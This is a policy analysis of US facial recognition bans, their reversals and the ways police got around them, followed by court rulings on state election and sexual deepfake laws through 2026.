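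Large technology companies moved faster than legislators. Within three days in June 2020, IBM said it would stop offering facial recognition, Amazon suspended police use of its Rekognition software for a year, and Microsoft promised not to sell to US police departments until a national law governed the technology. Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in 2021. Congress has not passed the law Microsoft asked for, so the company's condition for selling to police remains unmet.

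The companies made these pledges during the protests that followed the murder of George Floyd, so the city bans may not have prompted them, although eight of the places on Tracol's list had acted by then. The industry had lobbied hard against bans until shortly before, according to New America's *With Congress Passing on Police Surveillance Bills, Cities and States Take up* (2020). Police could also still use other suppliers. In January 2021 Miami detectives were running photographs of the Capitol rioters through software from Clearview AI, a specialist company, according to The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition Despite Bans* (2021).

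### The reversals

Several of the most prominent restrictions did not last, or lasted only with new exceptions:

| Place | Original measure | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| California | Three-year moratorium on facial recognition in police body cameras, passed in 2019 | Expired on January 1, 2023 |
| Vermont | Ban on police use, 2020 | Legislature added an exception for child sexual exploitation cases |
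| New Orleans | Ban on police use, December 2020 | Council repealed it in July 2022 |
| Virginia | Ban on local police use, 2021 | Legislature ended it in July 2022 |
| Baltimore | Temporary ban on use by city agencies and private parties, 2021 | Lapsed at the end of 2022 |

The California and Baltimore measures had expiry dates, so they could lapse without being repealed. An expiry date can make a ban easier to pass, but supporters must then win a second vote to keep it after the original scandal has faded.

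The only reason Tracol gives for the reconsiderations is the rise in violent crime. Murders in the United States rose by almost 30% in 2020, and officials in New Orleans argued that the ban hampered the police. Reuters' *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* also cites increased lobbying by developers of the software. The industry relies heavily on individual successes to make its case. For example, the Security Industry Association's advocacy page, *Issue*, cites the case of the gunman who killed five people at a Maryland newspaper in 2018.

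Such cases show that the software can help, but not how often it does, or whether crime rises without it. Murders rose across the country in 2020, in cities with and without bans, so the national figures can't show that bans were to blame. New Orleans, which repealed its ban, provides a small test of what a city gains by doing so. Between October 2022 and July 2023, after the repeal, its police made 15 requests to use facial recognition. Police cancelled one after identifying the suspect another way, and the department refused another because the rules didn't allow facial recognition for that crime. The other 13 searches produced five possible matches, two of them wrong, and no arrests.

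The New Orleans results make it unlikely that the ban had been a large obstacle to solving crimes, but nine months in one city is too little to show that the technology has no value. Police in western New York arrested a bank robbery suspect with its help. Tracol notes that there is no clear quantifiable evidence of the benefits of police facial recognition, and calls for an assessment of how well police have complied with the bans and what the bans have achieved.

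The places that gave up bans still restrict how police use facial recognition. New Orleans limits searches to violent crimes and missing persons. Virginia's local police may search without a warrant if they have reasonable suspicion that the person committed a crime. Washington and Colorado never banned police use, but they require accountability reports, testing and oversight before agencies deploy the software, according to the New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Slowing Down Artificial Intelligence in Policing* (2026). Several states also forbid police to arrest someone based only on a facial recognition match.

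Whether such conditions count as progress depends on what they replaced. Virginia's replaced a ban, so they loosened the rules. Colorado's tightened them, and did so for every agency in the state, whereas a city ban covers only one city. Both state laws still deal with a single use of AI, so neither is an example of wider AI regulation.

### Milwaukee and the bans still in force

On February 5, 2026, more than 60 residents attended a meeting of Milwaukee's Fire and Police Commission about facial recognition. Commissioners learned that the police had kept using the software while drafting a policy for it. Within a day, Police Chief Jeffrey Norman banned its use, and the department stopped seeking permanent access. It had been considering trading 2.5 million jail and booking photographs for the software, according to the Wisconsin Examiner's *Public outcry over facial recognition technology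 leads Milwaukee police to ban it*.

Milwaukee's ban is weaker than San Francisco's because it is a directive that the police chief can withdraw, and the department said it would last until the policy was ready. The commission could not easily have imposed a ban itself, because Wisconsin's legislature had removed its power to make police policy. The police union objected that restricting the technology would put residents and officers in more danger. Blake (2026) reported in *Despite police department ban, facial recognition technology lingers in Milwaukee's criminal justice* that police were still not using the software in September, though cases that had involved it remained in the courts.

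Milwaukee then turned to restricting license plate readers. These cameras, supplied by Flock Safety, use AI to record and search for passing vehicles. In August the mayor limited how police could use them (WMPL, *Stopping short of ban, Milwaukee mayor announces limitations for Flock camera use*, 2026). County supervisors ordered 42 of them off county parkland (Kilmer, *MKE County*, 2026), and in late October the city council moved to take control of how police use the rest.

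The same worries, especially about federal immigration agents, probably drove the campaigns against both facial recognition and plate readers. The limits on plate readers came within nine months of the facial recognition ban, which makes it look as if one led to the other. But residents were already criticizing the plate readers at the February hearing, before the chief had banned anything.

The backlash against plate readers also reached cities not on Tracol's list. San Diego's council voted on November 16 to end the city's surveillance camera program (McWhinney, 2026, *San Diego City Council Cans Surveillance Cams*). In New Bedford, Massachusetts, the council overrode the mayor's veto to ban Flock's readers, although the contract had already expired and the cameras had been off since August (Focal News, 2026, *New Bedford City Council Overrides Mayor's Veto, Bans Flock License Plate Cameras*).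 Flock says that more than 6,000 communities use its technology, so the cities leaving it are still few by comparison.

Tracol wrote in 2025 that all sixteen listed bans were still in force, though Springfield's was a moratorium that ran only until 2025 and may since have ended. Adding Boston, Austin and Anchorage, which Tracol leaves out, gives an estimate of about 18 local bans, not counting Milwaukee's directive. The total has therefore barely changed since 2021, in a country with roughly 18,000 police agencies. Even with bans in place, officers in San Francisco and Austin have asked other agencies to run searches for them, according to Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others to do*.

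### Did the cities go on to regulate other AI?

Anchorage offers the best evidence that a ban can lead to something wider. The assembly adopted its facial recognition ban in 2023, and in August 2026 three members, including Daniel Volland, a sponsor of the ban, introduced a bill to replace the whole chapter of city law that contained it. The bill, the Anchorage Assembly's *AO No. 2026-108* (2026), would extend the ban's approach to all surveillance technology, which city agencies could use only if the chapter allowed it.

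Under the bill, an agency that wanted a new tool would have to publish a report on its capabilities, costs, data sharing and effect on privacy at least 14 days before a public hearing. The agency would also have to disclose whether any comparable place had stopped using the same technology or vendor in the previous three years. The assembly could approve the tool for 90 days at a time, and only a further ordinance could make the approval permanent. The bill also covered free trials, and an agency would have to switch off any new features a vendor added until the assembly approved them.

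Anchorage Assembly members amended the bill, then passed it 11 to 1 in November. They rejected new limits on searches of plate reader data and left the 14-day retention limit in police policy, which the police can change themselves, according to Alaska News' *Anchorage passes surveillance rules, rejects new limits on plate reader searches* (2026).

The bill took a sponsor, a definition and part of its legal framework from the ban, but its sponsors said they were responding to a police surveillance contract. The assembly had approved the $11.8 million contract in September 2025 for a police center able to receive up to 750 camera feeds. It did so two years after banning facial recognition and passed no new rules for the equipment, so if the ban made members more cautious about surveillance, the effect was delayed.

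Austin also bars its city employees from using facial recognition, with certain exceptions. In February 2026 the City of Austin (2026) put a draft surveillance ordinance before the council that covered plate readers and drones as well. The council adopted it in April, according to Citizen Portal's machine-written summary, *Austin Council adopts 'Trust Act' to add privacy reviews for city surveillance*. Portland, Oregon, passed a general resolution on surveillance technology in February 2023, a little over two years after its facial recognition ban.

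In Minneapolis, by contrast, a coalition had been working on a wider surveillance-oversight ordinance when the murder of George Floyd changed the city's politics. The campaigners dropped the ordinance to concentrate on facial recognition, and the council unanimously passed the ban in February 2021. The campaign for the ban seems to have displaced the wider law, though that law might have failed anyway.

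Cities that have not banned police use of facial recognition have also passed wider rules. New York City, which has never had such a ban, required bias audits of hiring software in 2021. In November 2026 its council banned surveillance pricing, in which sellers use personal data to set individual prices. The campaign group S.T.O.P. responded by again asking for a ban on facial recognition in places open to the public. Urbana, Illinois, is also not on Tracol's list. Its council gave itself a say over new police technology in August 2026, according to WAND's *Urbana City Council passes sweeping surveillance tech regulations*.

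The approval laws in Anchorage, Austin and Urbana are wider than a facial recognition ban, but they apply only to surveillance. They don't cover the software a landlord uses to choose tenants or the company that trains a large model. New York's audit law comes closer to general AI regulation, but New York never passed a facial recognition ban.

Campaigners in Detroit failed to win a ban on facial recognition, and the police kept the software. But the city council responded to years of opposition to the police contract by passing a wider ordinance, which requires community input before the city acquires surveillance technology.

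## How have police and vendors worked around facial recognition bans?

A city's ban on facial recognition binds only people who work for the city, so the simplest way around it is to ask someone else to run the search. Police officers have also received alerts from a private camera network, and vendors sell software that follows people without analysing their faces. Some of these workarounds used gaps in the wording that a better draft could close, but in other cases officers did things the ban already prohibited.

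### Borrowing another agency's software

In May 2020, ten months after San Francisco's ban took effect, a police officer investigating a robbery sent pictures of the suspect to a fusion center, an office where federal, state and local agencies share intelligence, and asked for a facial recognition search. Eight days later the same officer sent pictures from two more cases. In June 2021 a second officer sent images of a stabbing suspect to a fusion center and then to the police in neighbouring Daly City. None of the searches produced a match. A colleague recognised the stabbing suspect after the department circulated three alerts asking for help.

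The San Francisco Police Department (2023) reported four such requests in a letter to the Board of Supervisors. MacMillan (2024) reviewed police documents for the Washington Post and counted five searches, apparently because one request covered two cases. The police have admitted to six, according to Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use*.

A police spokesman told MacMillan that the requests broke the ordinance, although its wording had become less clear by then. The May 2019 text covered any information obtained from facial recognition. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 286-19* (2019), passed that December, applies the ban to the technology, and information from it, "on City-issued software or a City-issued product or device". A lawyer could argue that this wording doesn't cover a search on Daly City's computers. But the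 ordinance also excuses a department that receives a match by accident only if it did not ask for one, a condition that would be pointless if asking were allowed.

The San Francisco Police Department first trained officers on the rule 14 months after it took effect, and sent written guidance only in January 2021. Internal reviewers therefore classed one officer's improper use as a "policy failure", according to the department's *Second Quarter 2022 Disciplinary Review Board Findings and Recommendations* (2022). The delay may excuse the 2020 requests, but the stabbing requests came five months after the guidance. The city imposed no consequences on the department.

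The clause on accidental matches leaves a gap. In 2020 San Francisco police sent out a bulletin with a photo of a man suspected of firing a gun, and the region's fusion center replied with a name from its facial recognition software. The director told The Markup that the center runs a facial recognition search whenever it gets an identification request. So an officer who wants a search only has to circulate a photo and wait. Chesa Boudin, a former San Francisco district attorney, told MacMillan that the police commonly did this. The police spokesman called his claim an "outlandish conspiracy theory", and the department says several officers had recognised the gun suspect on their own. The ordinance requires departments to log matches they did not request, but the only facial recognition report on the San Francisco Police Department's website is the 2023 letter, which lists only requests.

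MacMillan found that Austin's police had received the results of at least 13 facial recognition searches from the police in Leander, a suburb with a subscription to Clearview AI. Between May 2022 and January 2024, Austin officers asked for a search by email at least six times. In at least seven other cases, Leander sent results without a clear request. Most of the searches went through one Leander officer, whose name Austin detectives shared with one another. One detective replied "That's him!" to a set of photos, and prosecutors later charged the man with aggravated assault.

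The Austin City Council's *Resolution No. 20200611-095* (2020) bars the city from using facial recognition, or information obtained from it, for criminal investigations. If the city gets such information by accident, or the police see an imminent threat, the city manager must approve its use and the city must promptly tell the council and the public. A police spokeswoman said no department or city official had authorised the searches, which MacMillan uncovered through public records requests and confidential sources. Clearview forbids customers to share their access, and its chief executive said in 2023 that the company would restrict the export of results. However, the Leander officer appears to have copied the images into emails.

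Bans in other cities allow police to use facial recognition results from outside sources. The Markup examined 17 bans in 2021 and found six cities where officials said police could still do this. Pittsburgh's ordinance exempts technology "operated, maintained, and published by another government entity". Ricky Burgess, a council member, voted for the ordinance under protest and called it "window dressing". Madison's police said they could use results from businesses. Easthampton's police accepted results from other agencies but not from businesses.

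The police chief in Northampton, Massachusetts, claimed that officers could use both sources. A lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) disagreed, because the city's law forbids spending any staff time on facial recognition and has no exceptions. Until a court rules on such a dispute, officers follow the police chief's reading.

### People whom a ban does not bind

The limits that replaced New Orleans's ban in 2022 required trained examiners at a state facility to run each search. Those rules were written for searches by police. Project NOLA, a nonprofit, ran a network of 200 facial recognition cameras that residents and businesses had installed on private property. When a camera detected someone on a wanted list, officers who had downloaded the group's app received an alert with the location, according to The Marshall Project's *How AI-Powered Police Forces Watch Your Every Move*.

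The alerts contributed to dozens of arrests over two years, and supporters credit them with helping to cut crime. The alerts were also more intrusive than the searches the council had regulated, because the cameras checked passers-by against a list instead of starting with a picture of one suspect, and no state examiner reviewed the results. The Washington Post exposed the arrangement in 2025. Shortly before the article appeared, the police said they would suspend the alerts, but a suspension does not close the gap in the ordinance.

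San Francisco's ban might not have stopped this either. Its exception for accidental matches would not apply, because an officer who installs such an app has asked for its alerts. But the words "City-issued" would cover an app on a work phone more clearly than one on the officer's own phone. A separate policy, which the San Francisco Police Department (2023) put before its oversight commission, bars the police from using facial recognition on footage from private cameras.

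Even Portland, Oregon's ban on private use of facial recognition (*Prohibit the use of Face Recognition Technologies by private entities*) may not cover a street-facing camera on a private house.

A city's ban may not bind every law enforcement office in that city. San Francisco's district attorney and sheriff can exempt themselves by certifying that the ordinance would obstruct their investigations, because California law stops cities from interfering with those offices. Both have done so, and their exempt tools include facial recognition software, according to the San Francisco Controller's Office's *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (2025). In March 2024 voters approved Proposition E, which also exempted police drones in vehicle pursuits. The Controller's Office notes that those drones may use facial recognition.

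City bans on facial recognition do not bind federal agents, because American cities cannot regulate federal officers' work. An immigration agent who scans a face on a San Francisco street breaks no city rule. Cities can only limit what their own staff hand over to federal agents. San Francisco's ban applies to city departments and excludes federally regulated facilities at the airport and port, while Austin's requires the airport to follow federal rules but keep optional use to a minimum.

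### Software that does not need a face

Veritone, a software company, sells a tool called Track that picks out people in video by body size, gender, hair, clothing and accessories. It can follow someone whose face is masked or turned away from the camera. The Marshall Project, drawing on reporting by MIT Technology Review in 2025, notes that most laws on identifying technology do not cover Track because it does not use biometric data, meaning body measurements that identify a person.

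The ban leaves room for Track because the City and County of San Francisco (2019) defines facial recognition as a process that helps to identify or verify someone "based on an individual's face". The drafters knew about the alternatives, since they required the supervisors' approval for software that recognises people by their voice, iris or gait (the way they walk). But they banned only the kind that uses faces. Any city that copied this definition in full has the same gap.

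Track would probably count as surveillance technology in San Francisco and so need approval. But since Proposition E passed, the police may use a new tool for a year before submitting a policy for it, and may keep using it after that unless the supervisors reject the policy.

Track is weaker evidence of evasion than an officer's email because it shows only that a substitute is on sale. It is probably also only a partial substitute, since matching a jacket and haircut can link two pieces of footage but cannot identify a stranger as a database of faces can.

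### How much did the bans reduce searches?

The known searches in cities with bans are few, compared with those in two cities where police could use the technology:

| City | Rule at the time | Known searches or requests | Period | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minneapolis | Before its ban | 237 | Five years | 47 |
| New Orleans | Ban repealed, limits in force | 15 | Nine months | 20 |
| Austin | Ban | At least 13 | May 2022 to January 2024 | 8 |
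| San Francisco | Ban | 5 | July 2019 to February 2023 | 1.4 |

The figures for Austin and San Francisco are minimums. San Francisco's comes from the police, and Austin's covers only searches by one suburb. MacMillan found that investigators rarely mention facial recognition in their reports, even where it is legal. Secure Justice, a nonprofit that monitors police surveillance, sued San Francisco in July 2024, alleging that the police left several searches out of their annual reports, according to KALW (2024).

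Outsiders have had trouble checking whether police follow the bans. After the 2020 gun case, the digital-rights group EFF asked San Francisco's police for records on facial recognition and the fusion center. The police produced one document, then 20 more pages after EFF filed a complaint. They said they could find no agreement with the center, although two of their officers worked there and the police chief chaired its executive board. A year and a half after the request, the city's public records appeals body ruled unanimously that the police had broken state and local law.

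To match the earlier rate in Minneapolis, a smaller city, San Francisco's police would have needed to run about 170 searches over the period, 34 times the number they disclosed. Austin's police would have needed about 80, six times the known number. Poor disclosure could hide a sixfold difference, but it is unlikely to hide a 34-fold difference in searches that officers explicitly requested, so San Francisco's ban very probably reduced those. Its effect on matches that arrive in reply to a bulletin is unknown. Nobody has published a count of them, and there could be many if the fusion center searches every photo it receives.

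### Drafting against evasion

The obvious remedy is to ban the use of facial recognition results as well as the software. The ACLU of Northern California's *Model Legislation for a Ban on Facial Recognition* does this. San Francisco and Austin did too, but their officers still had other agencies run searches for them. The wording of a ban still affected whether such searches were legal. Pittsburgh's ban allows them, while a San Francisco spokesman had to admit to a violation. Worcester's ban uses the verb "request", which describes exactly what the officers did.

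Unrequested matches are harder to deal with. The fusion center's director told MacMillan that if his analysts identify a murder suspect, "we are not going to just sit on it". A city could forbid its police to act on unrequested matches, but few councils would want to defend a rule that made detectives ignore a tip like that.

Excluding the evidence from trials sounds tougher but would achieve little by itself. Police treat a match as a lead and do not present it in court, and most places do not require prosecutors to tell defendants about it. In one Austin robbery case, prosecutors pointed to the suspect's hand tattoo and to a video on social media in which he wore the robber's clothes. Throwing out the face search would leave both. (He says that he is innocent.)

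An exclusion rule would have to cover everything the search led to, and defendants would need a right to know a search took place. In Davis Vanguard's *Secure Justice Sues SFPD for Violating Facial Recognition Ban*, Secure Justice warned that prosecutors might have to drop cases because the defence never received information it was entitled to. That risk may deter police more than the ban itself does.

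Private lawsuits let residents enforce a ban when officials will not. In San Francisco, a resident must first give the city written notice and 30 days to correct the violation. It is unclear how the city could correct a search that has already happened, and a department might argue that reminding officers of the ban is enough. Residents who win get a court order and their legal fees, but no damages.

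Secure Justice's suit covers the borrowed searches and 42 missing policies for other surveillance tools, according to 48 Hills' *A move to undermine SF's law that controls police surveillance* (2025). The group was still litigating two years after filing, its director said in 48 Hills' *What happened to SF's privacy culture?* (2026). An earlier suit under the same ordinance, over police access to live footage from 400 cameras for about a week, failed. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Williams v. San Francisco* records that a judge ruled in February 2022 that departments could keep using technology they had used before the ordinance.

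In September 2025, San Francisco supervisor Matt Dorsey proposed curbing the right to recover legal fees, which he says encourages "baseless but costly lawsuits". EFF replied that residents need lawyers to enforce the law, and lawyers need to be paid. The proposal was still pending in mid-2026, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

In May 2026, San Francisco's police audited their license plate readers and found that other agencies had searched the network on behalf of federal and out-of-state agencies, which California law forbids, according to KTVU's *SFPD audit shows Flock cameras accessed on behalf of federal, out-of-state agencies*. They could find this because the system logs searches. A face search requested by email leaves no entry in any system the city runs. The useful log is with the agency that ran the search, in Leander's Clearview account or at the fusion center, and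 a city could refuse to share data with agencies that won't open their logs.

San Francisco's Controller's Office found that no official was responsible for monitoring departments' compliance with several parts of the ordinance, and that the city learns of complaints only if departments report them. One full-time employee administered the ordinance, while San Jose had four, plus one part-time employee, for its privacy work. The auditors asked for stronger oversight, but in July 2026 the supervisors voted 7–4 for an ordinance that cuts these audits from every year to every five years, Mission Local (2026) reported. The cut was one item in 362 pages of changes that city lawyers prepared with a Stanford lab, which used AI to look for redundancies in the code.

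A ban can cover substitutes like Track if it defines the forbidden technology by its function, such as picking out or following a person by physical traits, whatever the software measures. But San Francisco uses a broad definition to decide which tools need approval, and a device that anonymously counts park visitors goes through the same process as a drone that can recognise faces. A ban that broad would outlaw harmless tools, so cities have required approval for broadly defined technologies and banned only facial recognition.

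Austin took the same course in 2026. The City of Austin's draft covers any tool whose data someone could link to an individual or group, and lists facial recognition as one of many examples. City staff had been working on it since the previous year and had studied what other cities do, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin City Council passes TRUST Act*. The council acted less than two years after the Leander emails came to light, so the failure of a narrow ban may have helped produce a wider rule, though the dispute over plate readers and park cameras is at least as likely a cause.

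## Why have some deepfake bans survived in court and others not?

City bans on facial recognition restrict public employees, who have no constitutional right to scan faces. Deepfake laws restrict what private people publish and what companies build, so those people and companies can sue, and many have. Federal judges have blocked election deepfake laws in California, Hawaii and Montana. Minnesota still enforces a ban on election deepfakes and a newer ban on AI tools that make nude images of real people. The outcomes differ partly because courts see the harms from election deepfakes and nude images differently, and partly because the people who challenged Minnesota's laws waited too long.

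### Banning a fake or labelling it

Only three of the 31 states with election deepfake laws ban certain fakes outright, and the other 28 allow them if they are labelled. When a law applies matters as much as whether it allows labelled fakes. Texas's ban covers only videos published within 30 days of an election. Montana's labelling rule starts 60 days before an election, while Hawaii's ran from February through November of every election year.

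American courts treat a ban as a restriction on speech and a compulsory label as compelled speech, because the label forces speakers to say something. Most legislatures chose labels, presumably because they seemed milder and therefore safer in court, but labels have turned out to be less safe than they seemed.

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, a political satirist known as "Mr Reagan", posted a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign ad in which an AI copy of her voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". California Governor Gavin Newsom denounced the video, and in September he signed two laws, AB 2839, aimed at people who post deceptive election material, and AB 2655, aimed at the platforms that carry it. Kohls sued within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a chronology by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. X, the video platform Rumble and the satirical site the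 Babylon Bee filed their own suits.

### The platform law and Section 230

AB 2655 required platforms with at least a million users in California to let users report "materially deceptive" election content, respond to reports within 36 hours, and remove or label any post that met the definition. A candidate or official who disagreed with a platform's response could ask a court to order the post removed or labeled.

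In August 2025, Judge John Mendez of the federal district court in Sacramento struck down AB 2655 under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. Section 230 shields online services from liability for what their users post by forbidding courts to treat the services as the publisher of that material, and it preempts, or overrides, state laws that conflict with it. AB 2655 covers posts made by users. Deciding whether to remove a post, label it or leave it alone is what publishers do, so a law that penalises a platform for the wrong decision treats it as a publisher.

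California appealed in September 2025. *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026) describes the state's arguments in order to rebut them, so it may make them look weaker than they are. California says that AB 2655 leaves platforms no editorial choice and therefore does not treat them as publishers. X replies that Section 230 prevents states from taking that choice away. The state also argues that platforms only have to respond to reports, not monitor their sites, and that they would be liable only for failing to follow the law. That last argument is too broad, because it would let any state get around Section 230 by passing a statute.

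According to the brief, Mendez found that at least 866 people counted as candidates under the law in the 2026 cycle, and that it could cover several hundred thousand "elected officials" nationwide. A platform would have had 36 hours to decide whether a clip of any of them was real, fake or a joke.

The Section 230 reasoning does not depend on whether election deepfakes are harmful or whether the Constitution protects them. Congress could create the same removal duty by writing an exception to Section 230, and it has done something close to that for sexual images.

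### Why AB 2839 failed

The court decided the other California case on First Amendment grounds. AB 2839 banned distributing digitally made or altered media that falsely showed a candidate doing or saying something, if it would look authentic to a reasonable person and was "reasonably likely" to harm the candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. It also covered fakes of election officials and voting machines. Anyone who received the material could sue for damages. Satirists, and candidates who made fakes of themselves, could publish if they added a disclaimer.

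In *Kohls v. Bonta*, decided on August 29, 2025, Mendez found that the law regulated speech based on its content, because it applied only to certain election topics. It also discriminated by viewpoint, since it banned fakes that hurt a candidate but not those that flattered the same candidate, and it set lighter rules for candidates and broadcasters than for everyone else. Any such law faces strict scrutiny, the hardest test in American free-speech law, under which the state must show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it.

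California tried to avoid the test by comparing deepfakes with defamation and fraud, which the First Amendment does not protect. Mendez rejected the comparison. Defamation law compensates people whom a lie has harmed, and fraud requires that somebody relied on the lie and lost something as a result, whereas AB 2839 punished fakes that were merely likely to do harm. Lying alone does not remove First Amendment protection, since the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), a case about a man who falsely claimed to hold a military medal, that the Constitution protects many deliberate lies.

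The state then passed half of the strict scrutiny test, because Mendez agreed that protecting elections is a compelling interest and accepted that deepfakes threaten them. He cited the 2024 robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice and told New Hampshire voters to stay at home. But he found that California had less restrictive options. It could have limited the law to false statements about when and where to vote, or to lies that intimidate or obstruct voters, or let only injured candidates sue. It could also have relied on fact-checking. Mendez pointed to evidence that Community Notes (X's system for attaching corrections to posts) and Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, were already fact-checking at scale, though Grok was at the centre of a deepfake scandal four months later.

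The disclaimer for satire did not save the law. The disclaimer would have filled the whole screen in many videos, and Mendez wrote that a compulsory label on a parody "would kill the joke". He also found the law too vague, partly because, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, California could not say whether Kohls's own video broke the law.

The free-speech objection is strongest on who may sue. Under AB 2839, any viewer could sue a critic of a politician, and the threat of a lawsuit might silence people whose videos were legal. The objection is weaker on counter-speech, the idea that the remedy for a lie is a true reply. California's expert testified that false videos spread too fast for governments to correct, and a voter who sees a fake on the eve of the election may never see the correction.

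California's appeal seems to concern only AB 2655, so the First Amendment ruling against AB 2839 probably stands. The challengers have also asked the Ninth Circuit to hold AB 2655 unconstitutional, which would let the court rule on election deepfakes more generally.

### Hawaii, Montana and the trouble with labels

Hawaii's Act 191 set fines and jail terms for recklessly distributing deceptive fakes that could harm a candidate or change votes, but it exempted any fake with a clearly visible disclaimer. Judge Shanlyn Park permanently blocked it in late January 2026. Calvert (2026), in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, welcomed the ruling as a victory for satire. One plaintiff, a Honolulu resident, plans to post an AI image of the governor holding a sign that reads "Satire and parody require labels". Like Mendez, Park accepted that the state had a compelling interest but found that it had less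 restrictive alternatives: crowd-sourced fact-checking, public corrections by the state, a database of deceptive content, and lessons in spotting fakes.

Calvert traces counter-speech to *Whitney v. California* (1927), where more speech is the remedy for falsehood "if there be time". That condition is a reason to allow a ban in the last days of a campaign, when there is no time to respond, but it supports Hawaii's law less because that law applied for ten months.

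Montana's law, SB 25, came closer to a pure labelling rule. It required a disclaimer on AI-made ads that depict a candidate or party with intent to injure their reputation or deceive voters. A political committee run by Dan Bartel, a former state legislator, mailed flyers with AI-altered pictures of candidates holding pride flags and wearing pronoun pins. The flags and pins were meant to symbolise bills the candidates had supported. Another flyer showed a candidate pumping ten-dollar bills out of a petrol pump. Three candidates complained, and the state's Commissioner of Political Practices opened an investigation.

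The law's sponsor defended it as only requiring disclosure, according to KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court* (2026). But in September 2026 Judge Susan Watters held that the law probably violates the First Amendment, for the same reasons the other laws had failed in court. Although the commissioner had said he would dismiss the complaints, Watters ruled that this did not end the case. Her order protects only Bartel and his committee. AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen* explains that she cited *Trump v. CASA*, the 2025 decision in which the Supreme Court limited injunctions that cover people who have not sued. Everyone else in Montana still had to label their deepfakes before the November election.

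Montana's flyers illustrate both sides of the argument. No reader would take the banknotes at the petrol pump for a photograph, and a politician who uses the law against that picture is punishing criticism. But a reader might well believe a photo of a conservative candidate with a pride flag, and Bartel could easily have added a small line of text. Drafting a rule that separates the two is difficult because both pictures came from the same campaign and drew complaints under the same rule.

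### Why Minnesota's bans are still standing

Minnesota's 2023 election deepfake ban remains in force even though it restricts more speech than other such bans, forbidding certain fakes even when they are labeled. State representative Mary Franson and Kohls challenged it in September 2024. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reported that the Eighth Circuit refused in February 2026 to suspend the law while the case continues, because Franson had waited 16 months after its passage to ask. But the judges found that she has standing, meaning a personal stake that entitles her to sue, so a court can still rule on the law itself.

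X has had less success in Minnesota than in California. Minnesota's law punishes people who distribute a deepfake to influence an election, and X said it doesn't care why users post what they post. Judge Laura Provinzino therefore held that X had not shown it was likely to break the law and could not bring its Section 230 claim, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. X amended its complaint, and in September 2026 the state asked the court to dismiss the amended complaint too.

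| Law | Whom it restricts | What happened in court | Main ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2655 (2024) | Large platforms | Judge struck it down, August 2025; state appealed | Section 230 |
| California AB 2839 (2024) | People who post election fakes | Judge struck it down, August 2025 | First Amendment; vagueness |
| Hawaii Act 191 (2024) | People who post unlabelled election fakes | Judge blocked it permanently, January 2026 | First Amendment |
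| Montana SB 25 (2025) | Publishers of negative AI ads without a label | Judge blocked it for two plaintiffs, September 2026 | First Amendment (provisional) |
| Minnesota election law (2023) | People who post election fakes | Courts left it in force | Late challenge; X's lack of standing |
| Minnesota nudification law (2026) | Makers of AI tools | Judge left it in force, September 2026; xAI appealed | Late challenge; no irreparable harm |

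No judge in the table has upheld an election deepfake law after weighing it against the First Amendment.

### What campaigns did in the 2026 midterms

*Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (Nieman Lab, November 2026) cites a count reported by Poynter, a journalism institute, that put the spending at more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. The multiple is so large mostly because campaigns spent so little in 2024, about $60,000 by implication. Groups affiliated with the Republican Party produced about 90% of the ads. Some ads used AI for images that would once have come from a stock library. Others were deepfakes, including a monologue that a Texas Senate candidate never gave.

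*Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Fortune, October 2026) reported that the Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI by October 11. More than 70% of them did not disclose the use of AI.

That is not a rate of lawbreaking, because nineteen states have no election deepfake law and the typical disclosure law covers only deceptive depictions of real people, not a synthetic sunset or crowd. Some bans also apply only near an election, so a campaign in Texas can release a fabricated speech in September without breaking the state's ban, then let supporters and news coverage keep it circulating into November. Shapanka noted in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms* that there were no federal rules on AI in elections and no consensus among the states, so campaigns and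 their vendors were working with outdated rules written for other problems.

Where a law did apply, somebody had to complain. In Montana, the politicians in the pictures did. The regulator then said he would dismiss their complaints, and a judge barred the state from enforcing the law against the sender while the lawsuit continues. After this, a campaign's lawyer could reasonably advise a client to skip the label and accept a small risk. Voters do little to deter campaigns either, since Jungherr and colleagues found that people who disapprove of fake videos do not rate the party that makes them any lower.

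The national totals show that AI ads became an ordinary campaign expense despite election deepfake laws in 31 states, and that one party relies on the ads far more than the other. That will make new laws harder to pass, even though Republican-led states such as Texas and Montana passed some of the existing ones. The totals cannot show whether campaigns in states with bans made fewer fakes than they otherwise would have.

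### Sexual deepfakes and the TAKE IT DOWN Act

Forty-eight states have laws on sexually explicit deepfakes. These usually punish the person who makes or shares the image, as British law does. The Online Safety Act 2023 made it a crime in England and Wales to share an intimate image without consent, whether real or faked, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 extended the crime to making a fake one or asking someone else to make it.

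Congress went further with the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, sponsored it, and the House passed it 409 to 2. The Act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-generated ones, or to threaten to do so. It also requires platforms that host users' posts to remove a reported image within 48 hours and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The criminal part applied at once, but platforms had until May 2026 to set up a reporting system. The Federal Trade Commission can penalise platforms that fail to comply.

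The removal duty closely resembles the one in AB 2655, which also starts with a user's report and sets a deadline in hours. But Congress wrote Section 230 and, unlike California, can add to the duties of the companies it protects. A federal law can therefore require a removal process for sexual images that California could not require for election fakes.

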